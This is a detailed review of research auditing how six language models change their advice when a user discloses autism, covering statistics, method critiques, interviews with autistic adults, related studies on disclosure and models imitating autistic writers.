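Stereotyped advice can affect an autistic person's life more directly than a stereotyped fictional character, who may change how readers think of autistic people. If a chatbot usually tells autistic users to go home when they ask whether to join a drink after choir practice, they may miss evenings they would have enjoyed. Wohn and colleagues tested whether disclosing autism changes the advice that models give. They collected about 345,000 pieces of advice from six models and compared answers to the same questions with and without the disclosure. They also asked 11 autistic adults what they thought of the differences.

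### From stereotype to dilemma

The researchers started from Wood and Freeth's list of traits, added stereotypes from studies of the media and from autistic people's accounts, and settled on 12. For each one, they wrote an everyday dilemma with two reasonable choices, one of which should suit a person with the trait. In the dilemma for introversion, the user's coworkers are going out for drinks, and the user, drained by a long day, can decline or join them. In the dilemma for poor social skills, a friend is upset about a break-up, and the user can offer comfort or suggest a therapist.

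Advice on a single wording of a dilemma could be due to chance, so each of the six models wrote 20 new versions of every dilemma, for a total of 120 per stereotype. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers left their handwritten originals out of the test.

A dilemma about drinks reveals something about introversion only if a model's advice depends on how introverted the user is. To check this, Wohn and colleagues put a statement about the user before each dilemma. In one condition, the statement described the user with the stereotyped trait, using words such as "introverted", "shy" or "antisocial", and in another it used the opposite, such as "outgoing". The advice differed significantly between these conditions in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. Of the other eight, four concerned meanness,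 two concerned being difficult and two concerned being dangerous. The high success rate is partly a result of how the dilemmas were written. The instructions for writing new versions stated which choice suited people with and without the trait, and the same models that followed those instructions later gave the advice.

The researchers then presented the same dilemmas with one of five phrasings of "I am autistic", and again with no statement about the user. Each model answered each version ten times in each of the four conditions:

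12 stereotypes × 120 versions × 10 answers × 4 conditions × 6 models = 345,600 answers

Each model therefore gave about 1,200 answers per stereotype in each condition. Finally, Wohn and colleagues correlated the effect of disclosing autism with the effect of stating the trait.

### How to measure a shift

The audit expresses the effect of disclosure as a gap between two shares:

gap = |share with disclosure − share without disclosure| / the larger of the two shares

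The largest gap on invitations was Claude 3.5 Haiku's. It advised declining in 892 of 1,200 cases (74.3%) when the user disclosed autism and in 186 of 1,200 (15.5%) when the user did not:

gap = (74.3 − 15.5) / 74.3 ≈ 0.79

Because the gap is relative, a rise from 5% to 10% and a rise from 40% to 80% both score 0.5, although the first changes the advice for 5 users in 100 and the second for 40.

The result also depends on which of the two choices is counted. One set of dilemmas asks whether to suggest a favourite film or try something new. Gemini recommended the favourite 95% of the time with disclosure and 64% without, a gap of 0.33, the smallest of the six models. Counted instead as advice to try something new, the same answers fell from 36% without disclosure to 5% with it, a gap of 0.86, the largest of the six. Differences in percentage points avoid both problems and are easy to calculate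 from the raw counts in the paper's appendix.

### Where the advice changed

By the researchers' count, disclosure significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations. The p-values in their appendix give 35, and the extra one is probably Qwen's result on honesty, which just misses significance there at 0.055. This table pools the answers of all six models:

| Stereotype | Advice counted | Without disclosure | With disclosure | Models with a significant shift |
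|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessive | Choose a familiar favourite | 41.7% | 82.2% | 6 |
| Introverted | Decline an invitation | 35.1% | 74.2% | 6 |
| Aromantic | Stay home instead of going on a date | 33.9% | 45.7% | 5 |
| Dangerous | Let an offence go instead of confronting someone | 36.2% | 42.8% | 5 |
| Unemotional | Give practical help instead of emotional support | 36.9% | 42.4% | 2 |
| Poor social skills | Suggest a therapist instead of comforting a friend | 41.5% | 46.5% | 3 |
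| Creative | Push for an unusual idea | 62.7% | 66.5% | 3 |
| Difficult | Demand that someone stop an annoying habit | 82.9% | 85.2% | 2 |
| Weird | Keep a personal story to oneself | 45.0% | 46.1% | 1 |
| Mean | Speak up about a mistake | 89.7% | 90.5% | 1 |
| Low intelligence | Give up on a hard problem | 59.4% | 59.8% | 0 |
| Honest | Tell an unwelcome truth | 63.4% | 62.5% | 1 |

The top four rows account for 22 of the significant results, and two of them show much larger shifts than the others. On invitations, the shift ranged from 28 percentage points for DeepSeek to 59 for Claude. Wohn and colleagues report that disclosure made models about 2.4 times as likely to advise declining. That figure is the average of six ratios, and Claude's nearly fivefold increase raises it. Pooling the answers instead gives a ratio of 2.1.

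The significance tests treat a model's 1,200 answers as independent, although they consist of ten answers to each of 120 versions of one dilemma. The results on invitations do not depend on this assumption. Even if all ten answers to each version had been identical, DeepSeek's shift would be more than four times its standard error. In that case, the shifts of four or five points that Llama and Gemini showed on confrontation would be smaller than one standard error. Comparing each version's answers with and without disclosure would be more sensitive and could settle whether these small shifts are real.

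Wohn and colleagues describe an overall shift towards safe, conservative advice. This fits the top four rows, but some of the smaller shifts go the other way. GPT-4o-mini told autistic users to push for their own unusual idea 82% of the time, compared with 70% for users who disclosed nothing, and Qwen and DeepSeek shifted in the same direction. GPT-4o-mini also advised autistic users more often to demand that a coworker stop an annoying habit (80%, up from 71%). Such advice risks conflict. Choosing a favourite film isn't social avoidance either, since the user still spends the evening with friends.

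The dilemmas also limit the finding about social events. The instructions for writing the invitation dilemmas gave their theme as declining "because I'm tired", and in the original dating dilemma the user is already anxious and unsure about going. The models may have given more weight to a doubt the user had already expressed. This could still be a stereotype if they gave an autistic person's tiredness more weight than anyone else's for no good reason. But the audit cannot show that a model would advise Nadia to go home if she felt rested and was looking forward to the drink.

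### Comforting a friend

Poor social skills came first in the students' list of stereotypes, and social awkwardness was a main theme in GPT-3.5's autistic characters. If the same belief guided models' advice, they would often tell autistic users to leave supporting an upset friend to a professional.

Three of the six models advised users to suggest a therapist significantly more often when the users disclosed that they were autistic. The rate rose from 47% to 61% for Claude, from 39% to 51% for GPT-4o-mini and from 33% to 38% for DeepSeek. It barely changed for Gemini, Llama and Qwen. GPT-4o-mini is the clearest case because it gave autistic users this advice about as often as it gave it to users who said they had poor social skills (49%).

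The stereotype of social incompetence affects some models' advice, but much less than the stereotypes about spending time with others and about routine do. The dilemmas could be used to detect such an effect, since all six models suggested a therapist significantly more often to users with poor social skills than to users with good ones.

The dilemmas on being unemotional come closest to testing the belief that autistic people lack empathy. A classmate is worried about an exam, and the user can offer emotional support or help with studying. Claude recommended help with studying to 61% of autistic users and 40% of others, and DeepSeek to 43% and 31%. The other four models showed no significant change. The shift in Claude and DeepSeek is ambiguous, because helping a worried classmate study doesn't show a lack of empathy.

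### Whether the stereotyped trait explains the shift

If a model treats "I am autistic" as meaning "I am introverted", the two statements should affect its advice most in the same dilemmas. Wohn and colleagues tested this by calculating Pearson's r across the 120 versions for each stereotype and model. Pearson's r runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two quantities have no linear relation.

The correlations were mostly weak. Averaged over all the stereotypes, r was 0.33 for DeepSeek, 0.28 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.22 for Gemini, 0.10 for Claude, 0.02 for Llama and 0.01 for Qwen. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one effect that goes with variation in the other, so an r of 0.33 corresponds to about 11%. Some combinations of model and stereotype had much higher correlations, such as GPT-4o-mini on creativity (0.77), Gemini on familiar favourites (0.60) and Claude on invitations (0.55). Wohn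 and colleagues conclude that stereotypes only partly explain the effect of disclosure.

Their caution is right, but this correlation is a poor test for a stereotype. Each share is based on only ten answers, and the resulting noise pushes r towards zero. If disclosure moved nearly every version by the same amount, r would also be close to zero, even if a stereotype had caused the whole shift. But r could be high without any stereotype if some versions are so evenly balanced that any extra sentence changes the answers, while others favour one answer so strongly that nothing changes it.

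The raw counts allow a simpler comparison, between the advice that autistic users received and the advice for users who stated the trait or its opposite:

| Advice counted | Opposite trait stated | Nothing stated | Stereotyped trait stated | Autism disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline an invitation | 18.6% | 35.1% | 55.1% | 74.2% |
| Choose a familiar favourite | 30.8% | 41.7% | 68.8% | 82.2% |
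| Stay home instead of going on a date | 32.9% | 33.9% | 54.3% | 45.7% |
| Suggest a therapist to a friend | 28.0% | 41.5% | 54.6% | 46.5% |

In every row, disclosing autism shifted the advice in the same direction as stating the trait, as a stereotype would predict. For invitations, though, disclosing autism shifted the advice about twice as far as stating the trait did. Five of the six models advised declining more often when the user was autistic than when the user was "introverted", "shy" or "antisocial", and Gemini advised it equally often in both cases. A model that only treated autistic users as introverted would have advised declining about 55% of the time.

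The rest must have another explanation. Models may have learned from autistic people's writing that noisy gatherings can be exhausting, which would matter more than usual for a user who is already tired. They may also become cautious whenever a user mentions a disability or diagnosis. The audit included no other label, such as deafness or epilepsy, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

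The dating comparison is less reliable because the words used to represent the stereotype have little in common. They include "ugly", "asexual" and "loner", but an unattractive person may very much want to date.

### Advice against confrontation

The dilemmas about danger are the hardest to interpret. In the original version, a stranger roughly bumps into the user and doesn't apologise, and the user can confront the stranger or let it go. All the models except GPT-4o-mini advised autistic users significantly more often to let it go. Wohn and colleagues count "dangerous" among the four stereotypes that most models applied to autistic users.

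A model might give this advice to protect the stranger if it believed autistic people were violent, or to protect the user if it believed they were vulnerable. The second concern has some basis because, according to the paper, police officers often mistake autistic mannerisms for threats or defiance. The model could also assume that conflict is unusually stressful for autistic people. Only one of these three beliefs matches the stereotype.

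The direction of the effects can help distinguish them, but the audit's formula discards it by taking absolute values. The correlation may have the same problem, because it is unclear from the paper whether the researchers kept the signs when they calculated it. Wohn and colleagues explain that a positive r means disclosure and the trait had similar effects, which is true only if the signs were kept. For example, if calling oneself dangerous raised advice to confront by 10, 20 and 40 points on three dilemmas, and disclosing autism lowered it by the same amounts, r would be −1 with signs but +1 with absolute values.

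The raw counts do show the direction. These are the shares of answers that advised confronting the other person:

| Model | Nothing stated | Autism disclosed | "Violent", "scary" and similar | "Calm", "peaceful" and similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61% | 56% | 43% | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55% | 58% | 52% | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65% | 52% | 43% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 68% | 64% | 70% | 64% |
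| Qwen3 235B | 66% | 56% | 62% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67% | 57% | 69% | 62% |

Llama and DeepSeek were more likely to recommend confrontation to a user who claimed to be violent or scary than to one who claimed to be calm. Disclosing autism made both models less likely to recommend it, and Llama advised autistic users in nearly the same way as calm ones. Gemini's and Qwen's advice did not differ significantly between users who claimed to be dangerous and those who claimed to be calm, so their answers to the dilemmas cannot show whether they associate autism with danger. Only Claude's advice fits the stereotype that autistic people are dangerous, because it was less likely to recommend confrontation both when users claimed to be dangerous and when they disclosed autism.

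Even Claude's result has another possible cause. Claude and Gemini recommended confrontation less often to users who called themselves calm or violent than to users who said nothing about themselves. The drops were between 16 and 23 points, larger than the drop after a disclosure of autism. Almost any statement about the user may have led these two models to give more cautious advice.

The audit is therefore weak evidence that models stereotype autistic users as dangerous, regardless of what earlier work found in embeddings. DeepSeek and Qwen advised autistic users against confrontation more often than they advised violent or calm users, which fits better with a stereotype of autistic people as vulnerable.

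The researchers could test this with material they already have. The prompt required each model to give a reason after its choice, so they could count how many reasons mention a risk to the user and how many mention a risk from the user. They showed a few of these reasons to the people they interviewed but report no such count. A reason written after the choice may not be what produced it, but a user would still read it.

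### What the prompts leave out

Wohn and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts differ from real conversations. No autistic user wrote them. Each began with the stiff phrase "I have the following attribute", and the model had to pick A or B. Without that restriction, a chatbot might suggest going to an event for half an hour, or ask what the user usually enjoys. A forced choice hides such answers and can turn a slight difference in preference into opposite advice.

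The disclosure also said only that the person was autistic. People who mention that they are autistic usually explain why it matters, perhaps because a particular pub is too loud. The audit does not show whether the label would have less effect if Nadia added that evenings with the choir are the best part of her week. That would be a good test of stereotyping, since a model that responds to individuals should give such a detail more weight than the label.

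A further weakness is that the prompts without disclosure contained no statement about the user. Other studies suggest that this matters. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) put 50 harmless medical questions to five models, either alone or after the user claimed to be a patient, a physician or a researcher. Each claim lengthened the answers by about 45%.

*CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined how six models respond to people in distress. The study added one sentence to the start of real social media posts, such as "I'm disabled", "I'm Christian" or "I'm a student", with harmless statements included for comparison. Several models attributed the distress to hardship connected with the user's identity, a connection the posts had not made. They did this more often when the identity was marginalised than when it was a majority one or the user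 disclosed none, so the effect was not just due to adding a statement. Autism was not among the identities, but the design would suit the invitation dilemmas well.

### Newer models and free-form answers

All six models in the audit date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since released more capable ones. Later studies have examined newer models or freely written answers but did not repeat the dilemmas about invitations.

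The closest study is Gupta and Buryi's *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026). They gave 24 questions to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without a profile of the user placed before the conversation. The profiles described people with autism, ADHD, dyslexia, or both autism and ADHD, and included preferences about format and tone. With a profile, answers had more headings and far fewer hedging words such as "maybe". Advice to hide one's traits and act normal hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 4, its average score went from 0.56 without a profile to 0.58 with one for Claude, and from 0.78 to 0.76 for GPT-5.

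Scores for stereotyping and for treating users like children were close to zero, but the two models that assigned the scores agreed no better than chance on either. Measures of agreement are often low when nearly every score is zero, so stereotypes may still be rare and newer models may have improved, but the scores don't establish this. The questions covered planning, technical explanations, distress and pressure to seem normal, so a model could do well on all of them and still advise autistic users to avoid social situations.

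In *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026) studied a different effect, whether models simplify their answers to expert questions when a user discloses a disability. They put 500 questions to five open models, each time with one of 26 disclosures, including "I am autistic." They report a clear loss of technical content, averaging 0.34 on an index from 0 to 1. However, the index counts only losses. The score rises if the answer given after a disclosure has fewer equations than the answer given without one, but it doesn't fall if there are more. Two answers to the same question would therefore score above zero even if neither user had disclosed anything, and the study had no such pair for comparison.

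Reading level is a better guide because it can rise or fall, and it fell by a little under one school grade on average. Disclosures of autism, ADHD and dyslexia, taken together, made the tone more patronising than disclosures of sensory or physical disabilities, though some of these prompts also mentioned a preference for plain language. The researchers also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, but only on prompts that had already produced large effects in the open models. Those tests can show that the problem still occurs in newer models, but not how often.

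In *On Speakers’ Identities, Autism Self-Disclosures and LLM-Powered Robots*, Hoehn, Philippy and Andre compared how four language models answered invented neurodivergent users who either disclosed or masked their identity. They found biases in how all four models constructed the user's identity, whether the task was to write a story, write a dialogue or answer a question using documents.

Disabled people who use AI assistants also report the opposite problem, that assistants ignore what they disclose. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), the most common failure was recommending something the user had already said they could not do. An assistant that ignored all disclosures would have a gap of zero on every dilemma in the audit, but it would keep making this mistake.

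## When a different answer for an autistic person is a stereotype

In the audit by Wohn and colleagues, models advised users who said they were autistic to decline invitations about twice as often as they advised users who disclosed nothing. Advice that is bad for one autistic person may be what another hoped to get by mentioning autism, so this difference alone does not show that the models stereotyped or wronged anyone.

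### The argument and its weak points

Suppose Nadia asks a chatbot whether to join her colleagues for a drink, and it tells her to go. She asks again in a new conversation, adding only that she is autistic, and it tells her to stay home. The case against the second answer has four premises:

1. The two questions differ only in the statement that Nadia is autistic.
2. That statement does not tell the model what Nadia wants.
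3. The change in the advice therefore rests on a generalisation about autistic people.
4. Acting on that generalisation can cost Nadia something.

The first premise is true, but people usually mention facts about themselves because they think them relevant. Nadia chose to add "I'm autistic", so it is also a request to take autism into account. Wohn and colleagues accept that ignoring a disclosure would be strange or even dismissive. But Nadia hasn't said how being autistic should change the advice. She may want reassurance that she can stay home, or a way to enjoy the evening despite the noise. Sometimes the user hasn't made a request at all, because ChatGPT and Gemini can draw on earlier conversations. Something Nadia mentioned in March while asking about headphones could change an answer about a party in June.

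The main reason to doubt the second premise is that autistic people and other people can differ on average. Suppose again that 60 of every 100 autistic adults, and 40 of every 100 other adults, would rather spend Friday evening at home. If a model advises equal numbers of both and tells everyone the same thing, it is right for 50 people in 100. If it advises autistic people to stay home and everyone else to go out, it is right for 60. The label carries information, and a model that ignores it will be wrong more often.

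But this policy also turns a 20-point difference between the groups into a 100-point difference in the advice they get. Asking Nadia would work better than either policy, because she probably knows whether she enjoys such evenings. Similarly, an employment expert in *Collaborative Job Seeking for People with Autism* (2024) says that telling a job interviewer "I have autism" may not convey what a person needs and can create misconceptions.

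Someone could accept the third premise but object that all advice rests on generalisations. A chatbot that tells tired people to rest, for example, is generalising about tired people. The objection is right, and it shows that the argument is incomplete, because a model can use a generalisation without stereotyping. If the model tells Nadia that some autistic people need a quiet evening after work, and asks whether she does, it hasn't assumed that the generalisation fits her. The argument also needs the premise that the generalisation determined the model's answer. The audit's forced choices are weak evidence for this, because they gave the models no chance to ask whether the generalisation applied.

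The fourth premise is open to the reply that caution is cheap. A missed drink is a small loss, while an evening that ends in exhaustion may spoil the next few days. If p is the chance that Nadia would be better off at home, advising her to stay there has the lower expected cost when:

p × cost of a bad evening out > (1 − p) × cost of missing a good one

If p is 0.4, Nadia would probably enjoy herself, but caution would still be the better policy if a bad evening were more than 1.5 times as bad for her as missing a good one. This is a reasonable argument for cautious advice, but it only applies to one evening at a time. Someone who declines every week may stop getting invitations, so the harm from each refusal grows. Nadia can also compare the two harms better than the model can, because she knows how long she takes to recover.

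Ignoring a disclosure can also be a mistake. A person who says that loud places make her ill has good reason to complain if a model then recommends a nightclub. The argument is only that models should not guess what an autistic person wants, and they can avoid guessing while still taking the disclosure seriously.

### What 11 autistic adults thought of the advice

Wohn and colleagues interviewed 11 autistic adults in the United States, whom they recruited through mailing lists and Reddit. The participants were aged 22 to 65, and all reported a formal diagnosis. Caleb Wohn, who conducted the interviews, is autistic and said so at the start of each one.

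The interviews took place over Zoom and lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Participants first saw three bar charts of audit results, each with a model's written reason for its choice. They then compared three pairs of freely written answers, one to a user who had disclosed autism and one to a user who had not. Finally, they discussed whether they would disclose autism themselves and how a model should respond. The researchers chose the examples, so the interviews show how people reacted to a small selection of advice to imaginary users.

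Participants disagreed about the cautious advice. A woman under 30 appreciated it because she did not want to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". A woman in her forties said such advice might make her more confident, because it would draw on more than her own thoughts. A man in his thirties called it self-restricting and said, "It's not helping you be you." Another woman in her forties was furious at an answer that discouraged a user from asking someone out, and thought such advice could do real harm. A man under 30 thought the same answer made some sense, although he was one of three participants who found the tone of answers after a disclosure infantilising. The paper's title comes from another of the three, who asked whether one cold reply was an advice column for Spock, the unemotional alien in *Star Trek*.

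Two of the harshest critics never used language models, while the two women who welcomed cautious advice used them a few times a week. Regular users may have grown more tolerant of such advice, or people who dislike it may avoid chatbots. With so few participants, the pattern could also be due to chance.

Many participants assumed from the bar charts that the models' reasoning was biased or condescending. They often viewed the advice more favourably after reading the model's reason for it, such as the user's comfort. One woman said she had jumped to a conclusion "more negative than the reality". Participants also tended to prefer the freely written answers to the charts.

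This is reassuring but also concerning, because a considerate reason for staying home is still a poor one for somebody who wants to go out. The shift in advice shown in the charts is visible only across many answers. An ordinary user sees one answer with a kind explanation, so it is hard for people who get stereotyped advice to notice it.

Only one participant said he would not disclose autism when asking for advice. He thought disclosure might change how the model phrased its answer, and preferred to ask follow-up questions. Most of the others would disclose, including several who had sharply criticised the advice. The man who called the advice self-restricting would recommend disclosure but warn people to expect conservative answers. One woman decided during the interview to tell ChatGPT that she was autistic. These participants did not want models to treat autistic and non-autistic users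 identically. Several would rather describe the relevant traits than use the label, and one suggested asking the same question with and without the disclosure and comparing the answers.

### The safety-opportunity paradox

Wohn and colleagues call this division the "safety-opportunity paradox". Advice that protects a person from stress can keep them from something they would have valued. People disagree about the same answer, and the same person may welcome caution in one situation and resent it in another. A model therefore cannot solve the problem by sorting autistic users into those who want protection and those who want encouragement.

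The "paradox" is better described as a trade-off, since an evening can be both tiring and worthwhile. The more serious problem is that the user can't see the model making this trade-off. If it recommends that Nadia rest, she can't tell from the answer that it would have recommended going out if she hadn't mentioned autism.

The researchers suggest that developers train models to separate what a label suggests from what the user seems to want, give users a control for how cautious the advice should be, or show how often a model would give each answer and why. They acknowledge that a control puts the work of choosing a setting on people who may not know what kind of support they need. Their advice on disclosure raises a similar problem, because explaining more may get a person a better-fitting answer but takes more effort.

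### What autistic people use chatbots for

If effort matters, autistic users may not want a chatbot that asks a question before every answer. In *It's the only thing I can trust* (Jang, Moharana and colleagues, 2024), 11 autistic workers sought help with their own communication problems at work from a chatbot running on GPT-4 and from a graduate student posing as one. Nine preferred GPT-4. Participants rated its helpfulness at 5.75 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.2 for the student. GPT-4 tended to assume missing details and answer at once, while the student often asked for them. Seven participants were put off by the student's questions, and four worried about GPT-4's assumptions.

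The design probably exaggerated this dislike of questions. With the first six participants, the student took just over three minutes on average to reply, and a session lasted at most ten minutes, so one question could use up a third of the conversation. A real chatbot can ask a question in seconds, or give advice for each likely answer without waiting.

A counsellor who coaches autistic job-seekers then spent two and a half hours reviewing the conversations. She found much of GPT-4's advice similar to her own and some of it misleading. GPT-4 told people to be approachable without explaining how, although the usual signs, such as eye contact, may be difficult for an autistic person. The advice also assumed that difficult meetings would go well, which could leave a worker unprepared if a supervisor refused a request. She was the only practitioner who reviewed the conversations, although Wohn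 and colleagues attribute her view to "practitioners". Only two participants told GPT-4 that they were autistic. After they did, it gave less advice that would require masking but still gave some, so in this study the model adapted too little.

Nobody followed the workers to see whether the advice helped, so it is unclear who was right. The participants liked the clear layout, privacy and earnest tone, but none of these makes advice good. However, Jang and colleagues point out that counsellors often encourage clients to conform to a workplace, which is not what every autistic worker wants. Their co-author Andrew Begel says in Carnegie Mellon University's *People with autism turn to ChatGPT for advice on workplace issues* (2024) that a chatbot trained on autistic people's problems might avoid the bad advice, but that some in the autism community would probably reject it.

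*Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens* (Carik, Ping and colleagues, 2024) gives a broader picture of what people ask for, based on Reddit entries written between November 2022 and January 2024. In the autism forums, about 35% of the coded entries concerned communication with other people, chiefly how to convey the right tone and how to interpret a social situation. Another 28% concerned emotional well-being. Only about 1.3% complained that chatbots' answers are too neurotypical, a complaint researchers often cite. The bias itself could be more common, since users may not recognise it from the answers they get.

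Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, studied 3,984 posts written between January 2023 and September 2025. Autistic users described how ChatGPT helped them start tasks, calm down and translate between blunt and polite language. One person, overwhelmed at a public pool, typed a few words saying where they were, what was wrong and that they were autistic, and found the reply helpful. Mentioning autism was useful there because the person also gave a situation and a request.

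The same posts describe risks. One user came to depend on ChatGPT for every email and called the result the "ultimate masking". Others warned that it agrees too readily, for instance with people who are trying to diagnose themselves. The same tendency could lead a model to tell an autistic user to "stay home" because it infers that they hope to hear this, even though the answer would look like concern for their welfare.

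Wohn and colleagues also cite evidence that some people feel able to discuss autism with a chatbot without fear of judgement. Their sources are a 2024 interview study by Dasom Choi and colleagues and *Autoethnographic Insights from Neurodivergent GAI "Power Users"* (Glazko, Cha and colleagues, 2025). Some participants in Choi's study felt they had to disclose autism to get advice that applied to them.

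Explicit instructions may serve such users better than the label. *Learning from Autistic Redditors*, a 2026 conference paper, describes autistic people who write their own prompts to suit how they think. Gupta and Buryi found that a user's profile alone made almost no difference to the average score for advice to act normal. When they added instructions to the profile, including one not to recommend imitating neurotypical behaviour, the score fell by 44% for Claude and 36% for GPT-5. But a permanent ban on that advice would not suit everyone. A job seeker in *Collaborative Job Seeking for People with Autism* said that he might hide his autism in an interview if he badly needed the money.

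### Three cases

These invented answers show three ways in which a chatbot could respond to an autistic user:

| Situation | Follows the label | Ignores the label | Asks about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks after a tiring day | "Autistic people need time to recover. Go home." | "Go along. It's good for the team." | "Do you usually enjoy these evenings once you're there?" |
| A first date | "Dating can overwhelm autistic people. Stay home." | "Everyone gets nervous. Go." | "Do you want to meet this person?" |
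| A noisy workplace | "Ask your manager for a quiet room because you're autistic." | "Most people get used to the noise." | "Which sounds bother you, and does your manager know you're autistic?" |

In the drinks example, tiredness is a reason for any user to go home. If the user is autistic, the model has reason to consider whether noise would make the tiredness worse, but autism does not show that this user would rather rest. Advising them to go home because they are autistic is therefore a stereotype, though ignoring their autism could push someone towards the burnout that one of the interviewed women feared. It is best to ask the user, and the model can do so while still giving advice in the same reply. It could suggest one drink if the user normally enjoys these evenings, or a polite refusal with an offer of lunch if a loud bar would ruin the next day.

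Following the label does the most damage in the case of the date. Being autistic does not tell anyone whether a person wants a partner, and many people are nervous before a first date. A user who is steered away may give up a relationship or conclude that romance is not for people like them. Ignoring the label is better, and asking the user is better still. In the audit's original version, friends had arranged the date, and the user might be anxious about making a good impression or might never have wanted to go. If the user never wanted to go, the model should support a refusal, for reasons unrelated to autism. If the user does want to go, autism may affect the arrangements, such as choosing a quiet café and agreeing on a time to leave.

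The answer that follows the label is closest to being right in the noisy workplace example, because the user has complained about noise and the model does not have to infer the problem from the diagnosis. NEXT for AUTISM's *Inside the Autistic Workforce* (2026) surveyed 417 autistic adults in the United States, most of them employed, and 51% found sensory overload at work very or extremely challenging. The true share could be higher, because the survey would have missed many people who had been driven out of work by such conditions. But nearly half gave a lower rating, so a model should not assume that an autistic worker who has not mentioned noise is struggling with it.

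If a worker has mentioned being autistic, a model that ignored it would withhold useful information. In Understood's *Neurodiversity at work survey 2026*, which covered neurodivergent people in general, between 31% and 40% of respondents, depending on the question, were unfamiliar with the accommodations they could get or with their legal rights to them. But asking a manager for a quiet room because of autism means disclosing it at work, and 70% of neurodivergent employees in the survey worried that disclosure would count against them. Jang and colleagues considered GPT-4's suggestion that a worker disclose autism highly questionable. The model should start with measures that need no disclosure, such as headphones or a different desk, and explain that formal accommodations exist. Before it recommends asking for one, it should find out what the manager already knows and what the worker is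 willing to reveal.

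## Imitating autistic writers and recognising hostile language

Describing an autistic person, writing as one and judging what other people write about autism are separate tasks. A model might describe an autistic woman in clichés but draft an email that her friends would believe she wrote. Another model might do both well and still miss the contempt in a stranger's comment about autistic singers.

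Researchers can check a model's description of autistic people against what is known about them. They need autistic people's own writing to judge the model's imitation of it, and autistic people's views to check its judgment of whether a comment is hostile. Both comparisons are difficult because autistic people don't all write alike or agree on what is insulting.

### What an autistic voice would sound like

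*Large Language Models as Simulative Agents for Neurodivergent Adult Psychometric Profiles* (2026) suggests that models could serve as "synthetic participants" in the early stages of developing psychological questionnaires. If the simulated answers were stereotyped, a questionnaire adjusted to fit them would suit the stereotype better than it suited autistic people.

Researchers have no agreed description of autistic writing for a language model to imitate. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that they have described autistic language as more repetitive and clichéd than other people's, but also as more idiosyncratic, with more invented words. It also found that an AI-text detector was significantly more likely to flag posts by probably autistic writers than posts by a general group. The true gap may be larger, since the general group probably included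 autistic people who had no diagnosis or had not mentioned one.

Models also imitate other people poorly. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that models struggled to match an everyday author's style even when given samples of the author's writing and a summary of what to write. A model told only that the writer is autistic has far less information to work from, so a weak imitation may have little to do with autism.

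### One sentence in two voices

In a May 2026 study, Rizvi and colleagues had language models rewrite sentences from Reddit, once as an autistic writer and once as a non-autistic writer. They obtained 13,274 valid pairs of rewrites from seven models and measured how much the rewrites differed from the originals in wording and meaning.

For wording, they used ROUGE, a family of measures that count what two texts have in common. A simple version counts single words:

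overlap = 2 × shared words / (words in the original + words in the rewrite)

Semantic similarity, which compares the embeddings of the two sentences, is meant to capture meaning. Three invented rewrites of "Loud parties wear me out" show why both measures are useful:

| Rewrite | Shared words | Word overlap | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Loud parties really wear me out" | 5 | 10/11 ≈ 0.91 | Almost the same |
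| "Noisy gatherings leave me exhausted" | 1 | 2/10 = 0.20 | Almost the same |
| "Loud parties never wear me out" | 5 | 10/11 ≈ 0.91 | The opposite |

A good measure of semantic similarity would give the second rewrite a high score, despite its low overlap, and the third a low score. But embeddings don't always capture the effect of a word like "never".

Rewrites in the autistic voice overlapped with the original slightly less, by 0.019 on average. On the simple measure above, if the original and its rewrite both have 20 words, this is about one extra changed word in every two or three sentences. The effect size, which divides the difference by the spread of the scores, was 0.21, so the autistic version would have the lower overlap in between 55 and 60 pairs out of 100, compared with 50 if the voice made no difference. With more than 13,000 pairs, the difference is very unlikely to be due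 to chance. The two voices did not differ in how well they kept the meaning.

The models altered the wording a little more for an autistic writer, but neither measure assesses whether the result sounded like an autistic writer. A rewrite full of clichés could get the same scores on both as one that an autistic reader would recognise as natural.

### Empty replies, invented grievances and talk about the task

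The failures that Rizvi and colleagues describe are more informative about stereotypes than the averages are. Some outputs were empty, and in others the model discussed the task instead of rewriting the sentence. Some added a grievance that was not in the original. For example, if Nadia had written "Choir starts on Tuesday", the model might have added a complaint that nobody there would understand her.

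The invented grievances are the best evidence of a stereotype, because the task was to change the voice, which did not require adding a complaint. They contrast with the cheerful posts that GPT-4o-mini wrote as a disabled person in the study by Bombieri and colleagues. Models may associate disability with cheerfulness in one task and resentment in another, so a single test of tone could miss either association.

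Empty replies are harder to interpret. The model that the paper uses as an example has a similarity of 0.859 between its two voices. That would be hard to achieve if it had usually returned nothing in one voice and a sentence in the other, so it must also have produced many ordinary pairs. Some of the paper's evidence also comes from models that it excluded from the main comparison. These can show that a failure is possible, but they can't support a claim about the seven models whose scores the paper reports.

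Rizvi and colleagues attribute the failures to alignment training, the later stages of training (including preference training) that developers use to try to make a model helpful and safe. This explanation is plausible, because a model that has learned to avoid offending disabled people might decline to impersonate one, or write about the request instead of carrying it out.

The study doesn't test this explanation, because it doesn't compare any model before and after such training. The models were also small, and such models often return nothing or fail to follow instructions for reasons unrelated to autism. Part of the trouble came from the prompt, which included instructions about saving files. Some of the output reflects those instructions, which shows that the model misunderstood the task, not what it had learned about autistic people. The paper includes only the prompt for the autistic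 voice, so readers can't check whether the other prompt was otherwise identical.

However, the clearest stereotypes came from a model that its developers had tuned to be uncensored. If safety training were the main cause, a model with less of it should have done better. Safety training could still be the main cause, because tuning a model to be uncensored does not restore it to its state before preference training. But the result fits at least as well with the simpler idea that models learn the stereotypes from their initial training text and that safety training sometimes hides them.

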